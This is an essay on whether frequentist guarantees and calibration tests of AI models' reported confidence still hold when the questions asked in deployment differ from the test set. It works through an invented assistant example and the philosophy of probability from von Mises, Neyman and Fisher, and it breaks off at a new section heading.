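# Frequentist guarantees and the calibration of AI confidence when deployment does not repeat

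## The question, an example and the terms

Frequentists treat a probability as the share of times an outcome occurs over a long run of repetitions, and they judge a method by how often it succeeds over many uses. Many AI systems now attach probabilities to their answers. For example, a chatbot may answer a medical question and add that it is "90% sure". Its developer can compare such figures with the truth on a set of test questions, and frequentist statistics provides guarantees about the results. But after release, people ask the system other questions, under conditions that differ from the test and keep changing, so it is unclear how far those guarantees still apply.

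In an invented example, a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 questions. The assistant adds "90% sure" to every answer, and 900 answers are right. Of the questions, 800 are easy and 200 are hard; the assistant gets 95% of the easy ones right and 70% of the hard ones. After release, half the questions people ask are hard. The unaltered assistant is as accurate as before on each type of question and still adds "90% sure" to every answer, but now only 82.5% of its answers are right.

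| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test, 1,000 answers | 760 right of 800 | 140 right of 200 | 900 right (90%) |
| Use, 1,000 answers | 475 right of 500 | 350 right of 500 | 825 right (82.5%) |

For simplicity, suppose that 95% and 70% are the assistant's true long-run rates and that the test sample happened to match them exactly. Someone who relies on "90% sure" expects 100 errors in 1,000 answers but gets 175.

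### Reported confidence and calibration

The "90% sure" is the assistant's reported confidence, the probability a system gives that its own answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to obtain it. Someone with access to a model's internals can calculate it from the probabilities the model computes for each piece of its output. Anyone without that access can ask the system for it, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues do with a prompt that requests an answer from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain. Asking works on any system, including commercial ones that hide their internal probabilities, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the number may partly reflect how the prompt is framed.

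People also differ over what such a number means. After interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, reported that interpretations of AI confidence are diverse and ambiguous. The frequentist reading is at least definite. A system is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

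P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the system's answer, Y is the right answer and P̂ is the reported confidence. Of 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 should be right. (On a rival view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out, a probability is a degree of belief, and 90% would describe the conviction of a suitable agent, not a rate.)

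The probability in this formula is over a joint distribution of questions and right answers, so it depends on a population, meaning the collection or source of cases over which we take the frequency. Calibration is therefore a property of a system and a population together. In the test population, the probability that a "90% sure" answer is right is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, so the assistant is calibrated. In the population it meets in use, that probability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825, so the same assistant is overconfident by 7.5 percentage points.

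The assistant's figure of 90% is too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones, and the two errors cancel only in the 80/20 mix. A version that reported 95% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones would be calibrated in both populations.

Real models seem to fall somewhere between these two versions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Their confidence varied with difficulty, but less than their accuracy did. In one task the models guessed how long a person would live, then gave the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. For a margin of one year, they reported 34.2% when the actual probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5% when it was 92.0%. A move towards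 harder questions should therefore hurt such models as it hurts the assistant, though less severely. The assistant's habit of repeating one round number is not so far-fetched either, since the six models without a separate reasoning stage gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports on the same task.

### The interval from the test

A test of 1,000 questions is only a sample, so a careful developer reports the 90% with a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. If a share s of n answers is right, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is then √(s(1 − s)/n), which here is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%.

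A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a rule whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of uses. This share is the rule's coverage. If the developer repeatedly drew 1,000 fresh questions from the test population and applied the rule each time, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain that population's true rate of 90%. The true rate does not vary from draw to draw. Neyman (1977) describes such a quantity in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* as "just a fixed, but unknown, number".

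The interval is therefore sound for the test population, but it excludes the rate in use, 82.5%, which is almost eight standard errors below 90%. A bigger test would make this worse, because 100,000 questions from the same 80/20 source would narrow the interval to between 89.8% and 90.2%. A more cautious margin would not be enough either. Miller points out that test questions often come in related groups, such as several about one passage, and that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. Tripling it here would widen the interval to roughly 84% to 96%, which still excludes 82.5%.

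*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. Both are 90% for the assistant. Its accuracy in use is a third quantity, because half the questions in use are hard and the test questions came from a different population.

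Published results need the same care. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, the top entry has an accuracy of 54.80%, plus or minus 1.94 points. Its calibration error, which measures the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, is 39. Exact-answer questions had to stump several leading models before they went to human review. The interval applies to questions that have passed such a filter. Most people ask easier questions, so accuracy in everyday use is probably higher than on the test.

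### Two ways for a population to change

A distribution shift is a difference between the population tested and the population met in use. The assistant faced a covariate shift, in which the mix of questions changes but the chance of a right answer to each kind stays the same. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes this as a change in the distribution of the inputs x while p(y|x), the probability of the outcome y given x, stays the same. Here x is the kind of question and y is whether the assistant's answer is right.

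In a concept shift, the chance of a right answer to the same kind of question changes. Suppose the 80/20 mix had stayed the same, but a new tax law had made some of the assistant's knowledge outdated, and its accuracy had fallen to 87.5% on easy questions and 62.5% on hard ones. The overall rate would again be 82.5%. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes how a sudden turn in the economy or a new loan policy can change the relationship between borrowers' details and default.

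Someone who sees only "90% sure" cannot tell which shift occurred, but the difference matters to whoever has to correct the figure. After the covariate shift, a developer who knows the new mix can reweight the old test results to get 82.5% without grading any new answers. After the concept shift, the old results for each kind of question are themselves wrong. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed in an unknown way.

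### What "not repeatable" can mean

People who call deployment non-repeatable may mean different things, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

They may mean that the mix changes. In the running example, repetition is still possible in principle, because anyone could sample the half-hard population thousands of times, but the developer sampled a different population. Researchers imitate this kind of change by testing a model on unfamiliar subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) presents a method for training models to report better-calibrated confidence. The training used mathematics problems, and the improvement carried over to two other question sets, GPQA and TriviaQA, although some miscalibration remained.

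They may instead mean that a case is one of a kind. For example, someone asks the assistant whether a particular company will survive a particular lawsuit. There will be one outcome, and no series of identical lawsuits in which to count how often the company survives. Neyman quotes Richard von Mises, who built a theory of probability on frequencies, as saying that the theory has nothing to do with how probable another war between Germany and Liberia is. This difficulty would remain even if the population never shifted.

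Or they may mean that the system's answers change what people ask it next. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they aim to predict. For example, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The assistant could similarly cause the move from 80/20 to half and half if people find it reliable on easy questions and start to bring it hard ones. A developer cannot sample D(θ) before release, because it does not exist yet. Retraining on the new questions may not solve the problem either, since the new answers can change the questions again.

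### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can put the case against guarantees in three premises:

1. A frequentist guarantee is about a long run of repetitions.
2. A pre-deployment guarantee takes its repetitions from the test population.
3. Deployment does not repeat that population.

So a pre-deployment guarantee certifies nothing about reported confidence in use.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. For premise 2, the sceptic can cite *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which treats the users, environments and conditions of a test as part of the claim that the test supports. Engineers who evaluate an automated car in certain weather and on certain roads need further evidence before they extend the result to other weather or roads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports premise 3. It states that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world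 behaviour, and that pre-deployment testing cannot anticipate every way a system will fail.

Some researchers who offer guarantees accept the sceptic's conclusion about their own guarantees. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a calibration method with a guarantee that does not depend on the form of the distribution, but notes that a shift between the calibration data and the test data voids it. The method still did fairly well without the guarantee. When the researchers calibrated it on one group of languages and tested it on another, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw output probabilities. This result is consistent with the sceptic's argument, which is about what a developer can certify in advance, because the researchers obtained the figure by grading the answers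 afterwards.

Each step is open to an objection. Against premise 1, Neyman held that the long run need not repeat a single problem and may include unrelated ones from astronomy, highway traffic and radiation biology. Against premise 2, a developer can draw the test cases from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does this by keeping the openings of past conversations and having the new model write the next reply. Against premise 3, deployment may repeat the test in the one respect that a guarantee needs, as when the assistant repeats its 95% and its 70% while the mix changes. Finally, the conclusion of "nothing" may not follow from the premises, because a weaker guarantee may still hold when the original is lost, such as a bound that allows for a limited change in the population.

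## Probability as the limit of a relative frequency

The sceptic's first premise, that a frequentist guarantee is about a long run, depends on what counts as a long run. John Venn, a Victorian logician, tied probability to a series of similar cases in which individual outcomes are irregular but the proportion of each outcome settles as the series grows. Von Mises gave an exact version of this idea in his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*. One of his examples takes a large group of healthy 40-year-old men and assigns a 1 to each man who reaches 41 and a 0 to each who dies first. Nobody can predict which men will get a 0, but the share of 1s varies little between large groups.

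Von Mises models such a record as a collective, an infinite sequence of results that satisfies two axioms. The first is that the relative frequency of each result has a limit. If a result R occurs n_R times in the first n trials, there is a number P such that, for any margin ε > 0, however small,

|n_R/n − P| < ε for every n beyond some point N.

This P is the probability of R in that collective. The second axiom, randomness, is that no place selection changes the limit. A place selection is a rule for keeping some results and discarding the rest. The rule may use a result's position and the results before it, but not the result itself or anything later. In effect, the axiom rules out successful gambling systems. Suppose an assistant gets every tenth answer wrong and the rest right. The share of right answers tends to 90%, so the first axiom holds, but the sequence is not a collective because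 a user who ignores every tenth answer is left with only right ones.

The definition of randomness has to limit which selection rules count. For any sequence of answers that is 90% right, some rule picks out only the right ones, so no such sequence would be random if every rule counted. Von Mises relies on the mathematicians Wald and Copeland, who proved that for any countable set of rules, there are infinitely many sequences whose frequencies stay the same under every rule in the set.

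A system whose use changes in a regular way can satisfy the first axiom and violate the second. Suppose the assistant from the running example receives the 80/20 mix in odd months and the half-and-half mix in even months, with the same number of questions each month. Its accuracy alternates between 90% and 82.5%, and its overall frequency of right answers tends to 86.25%. But if we select only the even months, the limit is 82.5%. On this theory, 86.25% is therefore a limit but not a probability, though the odd months and the even months may each form a collective.

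### One toss of a coin

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of frequentism. Finite frequentism identifies an outcome's probability with the share of cases in an actual, finite group that have that outcome. Hypothetical frequentism, which includes von Mises's theory, identifies it with the limit that this share would approach if the trials continued forever. The propensity theory instead identifies it with the tendency of a physical set-up to produce the outcome, so frequencies are only evidence of that tendency.

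Suppose someone mints a coin, tosses it once, sees heads and melts it down. For a finite frequentist, the probability of heads was 1. A hypothetical frequentist can still say it was 1/2, if the share of heads would have settled there over endless further tosses. A propensity theorist can also say 1/2, and applies that probability to the single toss. Von Mises insisted that a single event has a probability only as a member of a definite sequence, and that the same event can have different probabilities in different sequences, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

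Von Mises saw no sequence at all for some questions, such as whether Germany and Liberia would fight another war or whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, quotes him comparing the probability of winning a battle to the "work" an actor does in reciting a part. Physics has a precise concept of work, and it does not apply to the actor. Neyman preferred Andrei Kolmogorov's rival theory but appreciated von Mises's effort to keep probability separate from intuitive feelings about what is likely.

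Many philosophers consider the refusal a defect, since people seem to give meaningful odds for unique events. Hubert replies with the example of two coins, each tossed once and then destroyed. A theory may assign heads a probability of 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other, but it is unclear what the numbers describe about the coins themselves. The numbers make sense as degrees of belief, so Hubert would leave such cases to a subjective theory. That seems reasonable for the war with Liberia, but it means frequentism cannot fully account for how people use the word "probability".

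### Hájek's arguments and the replies

The philosopher Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in 1996 and fifteen more against hypothetical frequentism in 2009. Pruss (2012), in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, considers fourteen of the 2009 arguments strong against the standard version of hypothetical frequentism. Steeger reports a rough consensus that frequentists cannot rescue their analysis of probability by calling it an idealisation.

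The single toss is the best-known problem for finite frequentism, but there are also arithmetical ones. A coin tossed an odd number of times can never land heads exactly half the time, and Pruss notes that finite frequencies are always rational numbers, while quantum physics allows irrational probabilities. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, answers that every measurement has a margin of error, and that more trials shrink the margin as far as anyone needs. This describes well how physicists test a predicted probability, but it gives up finite frequentism because it treats the observed frequency as only an estimate of the probability.

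Hájek challenges the hypothetical form by asking how the melted coin would have landed on a second toss. It could have landed heads or tails and no fact determines which, so no fact determines what an infinite sequence of tosses would look like either. Such a sequence would also require a very strange world, where coins last forever and people never stop tossing them. Finally, the limit depends on the order of the outcomes. Given endless supplies of right and wrong answers, a list that alternates between them has a limiting frequency of right answers of 1/2. A list that repeats two right answers and one wrong has a limit of 2/3, even though it uses exactly the same answers.

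A limit does not depend on any finite stretch of the sequence, so a record of a million answers is compatible with every possible limit. When critics objected to infinite sequences, von Mises replied that geometry uses infinite straight lines although every real line is finite. Bruno de Finetti, the leading subjectivist of the time, rejected such comparisons. He argued that other sciences predict exact results under ideal conditions, whereas in probability theory itself a fair coin can produce any frequency.

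Hubert concedes that point to de Finetti and turns to physics for help. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the initial state of the universe fixes every later toss, so there is a fact about how the second toss would have gone. Hubert calls a behaviour typical if almost all possible initial states lead to it. An outcome then has probability p if the process is in principle infinitely repeatable, its trials are uncorrelated and its frequency typically approaches p. In symbols, for every ε > 0,

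lim (N → ∞) λ( |(X₁ + … + X_N)/N − p| < ε ) = 1,

where X_k is 1 if the outcome occurs on trial k and 0 otherwise, and λ measures the size of a set of initial states. This is the law of large numbers, with λ read as a measure of "almost all" and not as a probability. It constrains finite runs as well. By a standard inequality that Hubert cites, the left-hand λ is greater than 1 − 1/(ε²N) for a fair coin. In 10,000 tosses, then, the share of heads is within 5 percentage points of one half for more than 96% of initial states. A researcher named Kerrich once made 10,000 tosses and got 5,067 heads.

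This answers Hájek's question about the second toss for anyone who accepts deterministic physics and Hubert's way of measuring sets of initial states. But it is of little use to a developer, who cannot realistically derive a chatbot's accuracy from the initial state of the universe. Hubert admits that precise predictions from physics are mostly impossible for complex systems.

The defence that Vervoort published in September 2026 defines probability through repeatable experiments, without an infinite sequence. On this account, an event has a probability only if people can repeat it under similar conditions and its frequency stabilises, meaning that after some number of trials the frequency stays within P ± δ, where P is the probability and δ is a stated precision. The conditions are part of the definition, and they cover the object, whatever sets it in motion and whatever registers the result.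 In Vervoort's example, a robot that throws darts has a probability of hitting a given section of the board only while the robot, the darts and the board all behave as before. If a component fails and the throws get weaker, the old probability no longer applies. A die that gradually evaporates on one side has no stable frequencies, and so no probability of showing a six.

Hájek objects that frequentists appeal to trials that never take place. Vervoort replies that physics is full of such appeals, since textbooks define an electric field by the force that would act on a small charge placed there. The reply is fair, although "from some number of trials on" still covers trials that nobody has run. Vervoort treats the stabilisation of relative frequencies as a scientific hypothesis. The evidence for it is overwhelming for dice and decaying nuclei, but there is no comparable evidence for people's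 interactions with a chatbot, where the conditions are much harder to hold fixed.

Statisticians can avoid much of this dispute. Kolmogorov's now-standard axioms of 1933 treat a probability as a measure that obeys certain rules and do not define it as a limit. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) nevertheless describes Kolmogorov's philosophy as frequentist. To connect the mathematics with experience, he adopted Cournot's principle, that an event of very small probability will not happen. In Neyman's description, statisticians find frequencies that look stable, guess a chance mechanism that would produce them, and use the mechanism to derive rules for action. The mechanism is always hypothetical, and Neyman expected later findings to force its revision or abandonment. A "true rate" is then a quantity in a model, and what matters is whether the model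 fits.

### A record that never settles

Suppose an assistant gives 1 right answer, then 2 wrong, 4 right, 8 wrong and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before.

| Answers so far | Right so far | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 71.4% |
| 15 | 5 | 33.3% |
| 31 | 21 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 21 | 33.3% |
| 1,023 | 341 | 33.3% |
| 2,047 | 1,365 | 66.7% |

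Suppose an AI system gives one right answer, then two wrong, four right, eight wrong, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The share of right answers is exactly 1/3 after every wrong block and gets ever closer to 2/3 after the right ones. It has no limit, because each block is longer than all the earlier ones together and can always shift the share back. A tester who stops after 1,023 answers finds 33.3% correct, one who stops after 2,047 finds 66.7%, and more data would not resolve the difference.

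Sequences without a limiting relative frequency cannot be dismissed just because they form a set of size zero under the usual measure on infinite sequences. Von Mises pointed out that someone has to choose the measure, and that there are innumerable ways to do so. The usual choice assumes independent trials with a constant chance of success, and that assumption is in doubt for a system whose use keeps changing.

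Some theorists keep the frequency interpretation but replace the single probability with a lower and an upper one. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes these as bounds over a set of probability distributions. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson obtain the set from the sequence by collecting every value that the running frequency keeps coming back to. Here those values fill the range from 1/3 to 2/3, so "right" has a lower probability of 1/3 and an upper probability of 2/3, and so does "wrong". The two lower probabilities add up to only 2/3, whereas ordinary probabilities would add up to 1. Walley and Fine had earlier worked in the other direction, starting with a chance mechanism whose probabilities are intervals and asking how its frequencies would behave over repeated trials.

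The running example shows a milder version of the pattern if the 80/20 mix and the half-and-half mix alternate in blocks that double in length. The share of answers from 80/20 blocks then swings between 1/3 and 2/3, and overall accuracy swings between 85% and 87.5%, so the assistant has no single long-run accuracy. It is still overconfident when it says "90% sure", because 90% is above the upper probability of 87.5%.

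### Whether data about people have a true distribution

Machine-learning theory usually assumes that data are drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions…* that no such distribution exists for predictions about people, and that researchers should not assume one even as an idealisation.

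Much of Höltgen and Williamson's case concerns the choice of population. Suppose a developer wants the true probability that a person with a long list of attributes will commit a crime within a year. The developer could define it as the share of such people who do so, counting the whole US population over 10 years or over 20. Few people match the whole list, so the two shares may differ a lot. Or suppose only three of millions of borrowers have a certain very favourable profile, and two of them happen to default. A lender would hardly conclude that the true risk for that profile is 2/3. Höltgen and Williamson also trained models to predict income from US census data, using either 2017 alone or 2014 to 2017. In the four largest states, the choice of years changed about 10% of their tuned models' predictions for 2018 by at least 10%.

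Höltgen and Williamson add that learning theory can replace the distribution with a finite population, like an urn from which someone draws balls without putting them back. Suppose an assistant has answered 2,000 questions, 1,800 of them correctly, and a developer grades half of the answers. Counting the possible ways to divide the answers is enough to show that in more than 95% of them, the accuracies of the two halves differ by less than 3 percentage points. But the split into test questions and later questions is one particular division, and they note that treating all divisions as equally probable is an additional assumption. It would be a bad assumption in the running example, because the test contained 200 hard questions and the next 1,000 questions contained 500.

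Höltgen and Williamson consider the objection that all models are wrong and science uses idealisations everywhere. They answer that this idealisation misleads because it presents a prediction as an approximation to something that already exists, which hides the choices behind the prediction. They accept it for stable settings such as gambling devices. Their own census results may support a better objection, since the models' overall accuracy hardly depended on the years used for training, even though many individual predictions did. Their argument therefore seems strongest against a true probability for each person described in fine detail, and weaker against a rate for a specified large population. The specification needs to include a date, however, because they also cite earlier work in which income models became less accurate with every year after training.

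### The rate behind "90% sure"

Höltgen and Williamson make the same concession for pseudo-random number generators, which language models normally use to choose among possible next words. A developer can fix the model, its settings and one question, run the model 10,000 times and count the right answers. If 7,000 are right, 70% is about as good a frequentist probability as any obtained by rolling a die. The developer controls the conditions, and anyone with the same model can repeat the experiment.

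The assistant's 90%, by contrast, is an average over questions, and no known chance mechanism produces the questions people ask. The figure becomes definite once someone specifies the questions, for example all those that users put to this version of the assistant in January. The share it answered correctly is an ordinary finite frequency, which exists whether or not anyone grades the answers, and the puzzle about the single toss does not affect a count of a million. But this frequency describes only January's questions. A developer who calls 90% the assistant's "true" accuracy in general is proposing a model, in Neyman's sense, in which February's questions resemble January's. February's answers may show that the model is wrong.

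## What has to repeat for a confidence level to hold

The developer in the running example gave the assistant's accuracy a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%. Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) gives the standard account of what such a level means. It treats the unknown quantity, or parameter, as a constant, such as the thousandth decimal of π or the average income of Londoners in 1935. The data vary from sample to sample, and so do the ends of any interval computed from them.

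Neyman therefore applies probability to the rule that produces the interval. Let θ be the parameter, X the data before anyone has seen them, and L(X) and U(X) the two ends that the rule computes. The rule has confidence level c if

P( L(X) ≤ θ ≤ U(X) | θ ) = c, for every possible value of θ.

In an example Neyman gave in 1977, a statistician sees ten random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown limit θ. The largest, M, is below t only if all ten are, which has probability (t/θ)¹⁰. That probability is 10% when t is 0.794θ, so M lies between 0.794θ and θ with probability 90%. Whenever it does, θ lies between M and 1.26M, so that range is a 90% confidence interval whatever θ is. Neyman simulated 100 such experiments with several different values of θ, and close to 90% of the intervals contained the θ used in their experiment.

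Suppose the largest number is 100, so that the interval runs from 100 to 126. Neyman held that the probability that θ lies in that range is now either 1 or 0, not 90%, because nothing random is left. The 90% describes only the rule for computing the interval. He compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance in which the bank has the same probability of winning whatever the gambler bets on. The gambler's choice corresponds to the unknown value of θ, which the statistician cannot control and does not need to control.

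### Fisher's objection and the mixed long run

R. A. Fisher, Neyman's rival, objected that this approach presupposes "repeated sampling from the same population". Rubin (2020), in *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?*, follows the objection through Fisher's writings from 1945 to 1960. Fisher was criticizing the theory of hypothesis tests that Neyman had built with Egon Pearson, but the objection applies to intervals too. He accepted the theory for quality control in factories. An inspector who tests 100 light bulbs from a batch of 10,000 knows what the batch is and could draw another 100 from it. A scientist usually has no such batch. Fisher wrote that the scientist's population is hypothetical, that people could define it in many ways, and that "the first to come to mind may be quite misleading". For example, a psychologist who studies first-year students at one university may be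 sampling those students, students in general or young people in general.

The assistant's developer is in both positions. The developer can draw more test questions from the same source, much as one can draw more bulbs from a batch. The questions that users will ask are more like the psychologist's population.

Neyman replied in 1977 that the long run can consist of different problems rather than one problem repeated. He imagined a long sequence of unrelated problems. In each, a researcher tests a different hypothesis and chooses an acceptable probability of rejecting it if it is true. Over the sequence, the share of true hypotheses that researchers reject will be close to the average of the probabilities they chose. He invited doubters to make up a few hundred problems and check this on a computer. The same holds for intervals, whether the unknown quantities are all the same or all different.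 *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, which Neyman wrote before Fisher's objection, already describes a statistician who works on a thousand different problems and is right at the stated rate.

Suppose statisticians compute 1,000 intervals for 1,000 unrelated quantities, 500 at the 95% level and 500 at the 90% level. The expected number of intervals that contain their quantities is 500 × 0.95 + 500 × 0.90 = 925. If the problems are independent, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.90 × 0.10), or about 8.3, so the count will usually fall between 909 and 941. This calculation requires the method used on each problem to have its stated chance of success, but it doesn't require any population to appear twice.

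The reply works better for intervals than for tests. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses at the 5% level, 900 of them are true, and the tests reject half of the 100 false ones. The researchers will wrongly reject 45 hypotheses and rightly reject 50. The error rate among true hypotheses is 5%, as Neyman promised, but 47% of the rejections are mistakes. For this reason, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) recommend in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* that researchers report the odds of a correct rejection. Intervals avoid the problem because researchers make a claim with each one, so the error rate is the share of claims that are wrong.

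### Wrong models and shared faults

Strictly, the share of successes approaches the average of the intervals' actual coverages. That average equals the average of the stated levels only if every statistician has the right chance model, a condition Neyman stated in a 1937 footnote. If the 500 intervals at the 90% level rest on a bad model and succeed 60% of the time, the expected number of successes is 775, not 925.

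Neyman had seen a chance model fail in his own work on cloud seeding. In a five-year American experiment called Whitetop, the organisers were supposed to choose at random which days aircraft would seed clouds. Rainfall was about 20% lower on seeded days, over an area larger than the United Kingdom. Neyman's group then found that seeded days had been drier even in the hours before seeding began, in areas 90 to 180 miles from the target and directly or partly upwind of it. Seeding could not have caused that, so Neyman concluded that the randomisation had gone wrong. He wondered whether crews had stayed on the ground when the morning weather reports looked stormy. He thought the experiment supported no reliable conclusions about seeding, even though its organisers had described it as properly randomised.

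The developer's interval has a similar problem if someone reads it as a claim about accuracy in use, because the rule that produced it almost never gives an interval that contains 82.5%. Pooling this interval with a thousand sound ones from astronomy would leave the overall success rate looking fine but would not help the assistant's users.

The rule that repeats also has to include the tester's choices. Demortier, in *Constructing Ensembles of Pseudo-Experiments*, describes a physicist who sees 12 particles decay, 9 of them in a certain way, and asks whether the true rate of that kind of decay is above one half. If the physicist planned to stop after 12 decays, a result at least this extreme has a probability of about 7% when the true rate is one half. If the plan was to stop at the third decay of the other kind, the probability is about 3%. The same data give different probabilities because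 the two plans imply different imagined repetitions. Likewise, a developer who keeps adding test questions until the accuracy looks good enough is using a different rule from one who fixes the number in advance.

Neyman also needs the problems to be independent, or at least not strongly dependent. Suppose each of n answers has probability p of being right, and that the correlation between any two answers is ρ. The standard deviation of the share of right answers is then

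√( p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n ).

With p = 0.9, this gives:

| Correlation between answers | 1,000 answers | 100,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 points | 0.09 points |
| 0.01 | 3.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 0.05 | 6.8 points | 6.7 points |

If the answers are independent, the share that are right gets closer to 90% as the run gets longer. If every pair of answers has a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of that share never falls below 3 percentage points, however many answers there are.

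We should expect some correlation between an AI model's answers because the same trained model answers everyone. If it has learned an outdated tax threshold, everyone who asks about that threshold may get the same wrong answer, whereas a thousand statisticians working on a thousand problems will probably make unrelated mistakes. Miller's finding that related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test also suggests correlation. Its strength in ordinary use depends on how often people ask about the same things, since a model's answers about tax and medieval poetry may be nearly independent.

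### What the average is worth to one person

Rubin accepts that Fisher's objection does not apply to the mixed long run but considers the resulting error rate scientifically irrelevant. Suppose that over their careers, John's tests have an average significance level of 5% and Tina's 0.5%. John will reject more true hypotheses than Tina, which might interest someone who studies scientists. But Tina may have used a level of 10% for the one test that a reader cares about.

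This seems partly unfair to Neyman, because Tina states a level for each test and averaging does not erase it. A more serious problem is that the average is a very poor check on any particular level. If Tina used a bad model for one test in a thousand, her overall record would look much the same. A company that relies on 100,000 of an assistant's answers a month can plan around an average error rate, but a patient who asks about one drug needs to know how reliable the assistant is on questions like that one. A good average over all subjects is weak evidence of that.

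Rubin also argues that scientists cannot use Neyman's theory at all, because they are never sure which repetitions would be equivalent to the original test. That is too strict, because Neyman regarded every chance mechanism as a guess, and people can use a guess while they keep testing it. But the guarantee then holds only if the guess is right.

### The frequentist principle and calibration

Some statisticians have turned Neyman's reply into a general standard. Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, state the "frequentist principle": in repeated practical use of a procedure, its average actual accuracy should not be less than its average reported accuracy, and ideally the two should be equal. The word "practical" matters, because textbooks usually imagine new data for one fixed problem, whereas people actually use a procedure on one problem after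 another. Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, calls this the gold standard for frequentist evaluation. For intervals, the ideal version is

lim (N → ∞) (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ) = 0,

where cᵢ is the level reported for interval i, and zᵢ is 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if it does not. Valid confidence intervals for independent problems meet this condition by the law of large numbers, since cᵢ − zᵢ has an expected value of zero in every problem. The condition itself does not mention chance at all. A chance model comes in only when someone wants to prove in advance that a method will satisfy it.

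Berger imagines a computer program that reports 90% confidence on average, but only 70% of its intervals contain the true value. He calls this very misleading and thinks even Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, should agree.

Replacing the intervals with answers and the levels with reported confidence gives something close to calibration. The assistant fails the standard in use because it reports 90% confidence and is right 82.5% of the time. But the principle is weaker than calibration, which must hold separately at each level of confidence. Suppose a system reports 99% on half its answers and 81% on the other half, and is right 90% of the time in both halves. It satisfies the principle because its average confidence and average accuracy are both 90%, but neither reported figure matches its accuracy.

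A valid interval rule has the same chance of success whatever the parameter turns out to be. When an AI assistant says it is "90% sure", however, its chance of being right may be 95% on an easy question and 70% on a hard one, so its users can change its success rate by asking different questions.

Averaging can also hide bad performance. Demortier gives an example, originally from the statistician David Cox, in which a physicist estimates the mass of a particle that can decay in two equally likely ways. The measurement has a standard error of 1 after one kind of decay and 10 after the other. The physicist wants intervals that cover the true mass 68% of the time and are as short as possible on average. The best solution is to report the estimate ± 2.20 after a precise measurement and ± 5.06 after an imprecise one. The precise intervals then succeed about 97% of the time and the imprecise ones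 about 39%, for an average of 68%. The assistant's 90% on its test was also an average of a higher and a lower success rate, although the gap between its two groups was narrower.

Standard methods can have a milder form of the same fault. Bayarri and Berger examine a common type of "95%" interval for a success rate based on 50 trials. Its coverage is 100% when the true rate is 0 or 1, but falls to 88.4% when the true rate is 4.9% or 95.1%. They argue that people will use the method on many different rates, and that its coverage averaged over a range of nearby rates is always close to 95%. Demortier calls the principle "only weakly constraining" for this reason. He notes that physicists sometimes measure the same constant of nature repeatedly, but suggests that other features of the measurements, such as sample sizes, vary enough to provide some averaging anyway. That may not help a developer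 who tests an assistant on 50 questions every week. If the assistant's accuracy stays at 95.1%, the intervals will miss it 11.6% of the time rather than 5%.

Someone therefore has to decide which uses to average over. *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), a statistics blog post, also notes that frequentist evaluation is not automatic and involves choosing which frequency properties to look at.

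### A probability for one interval

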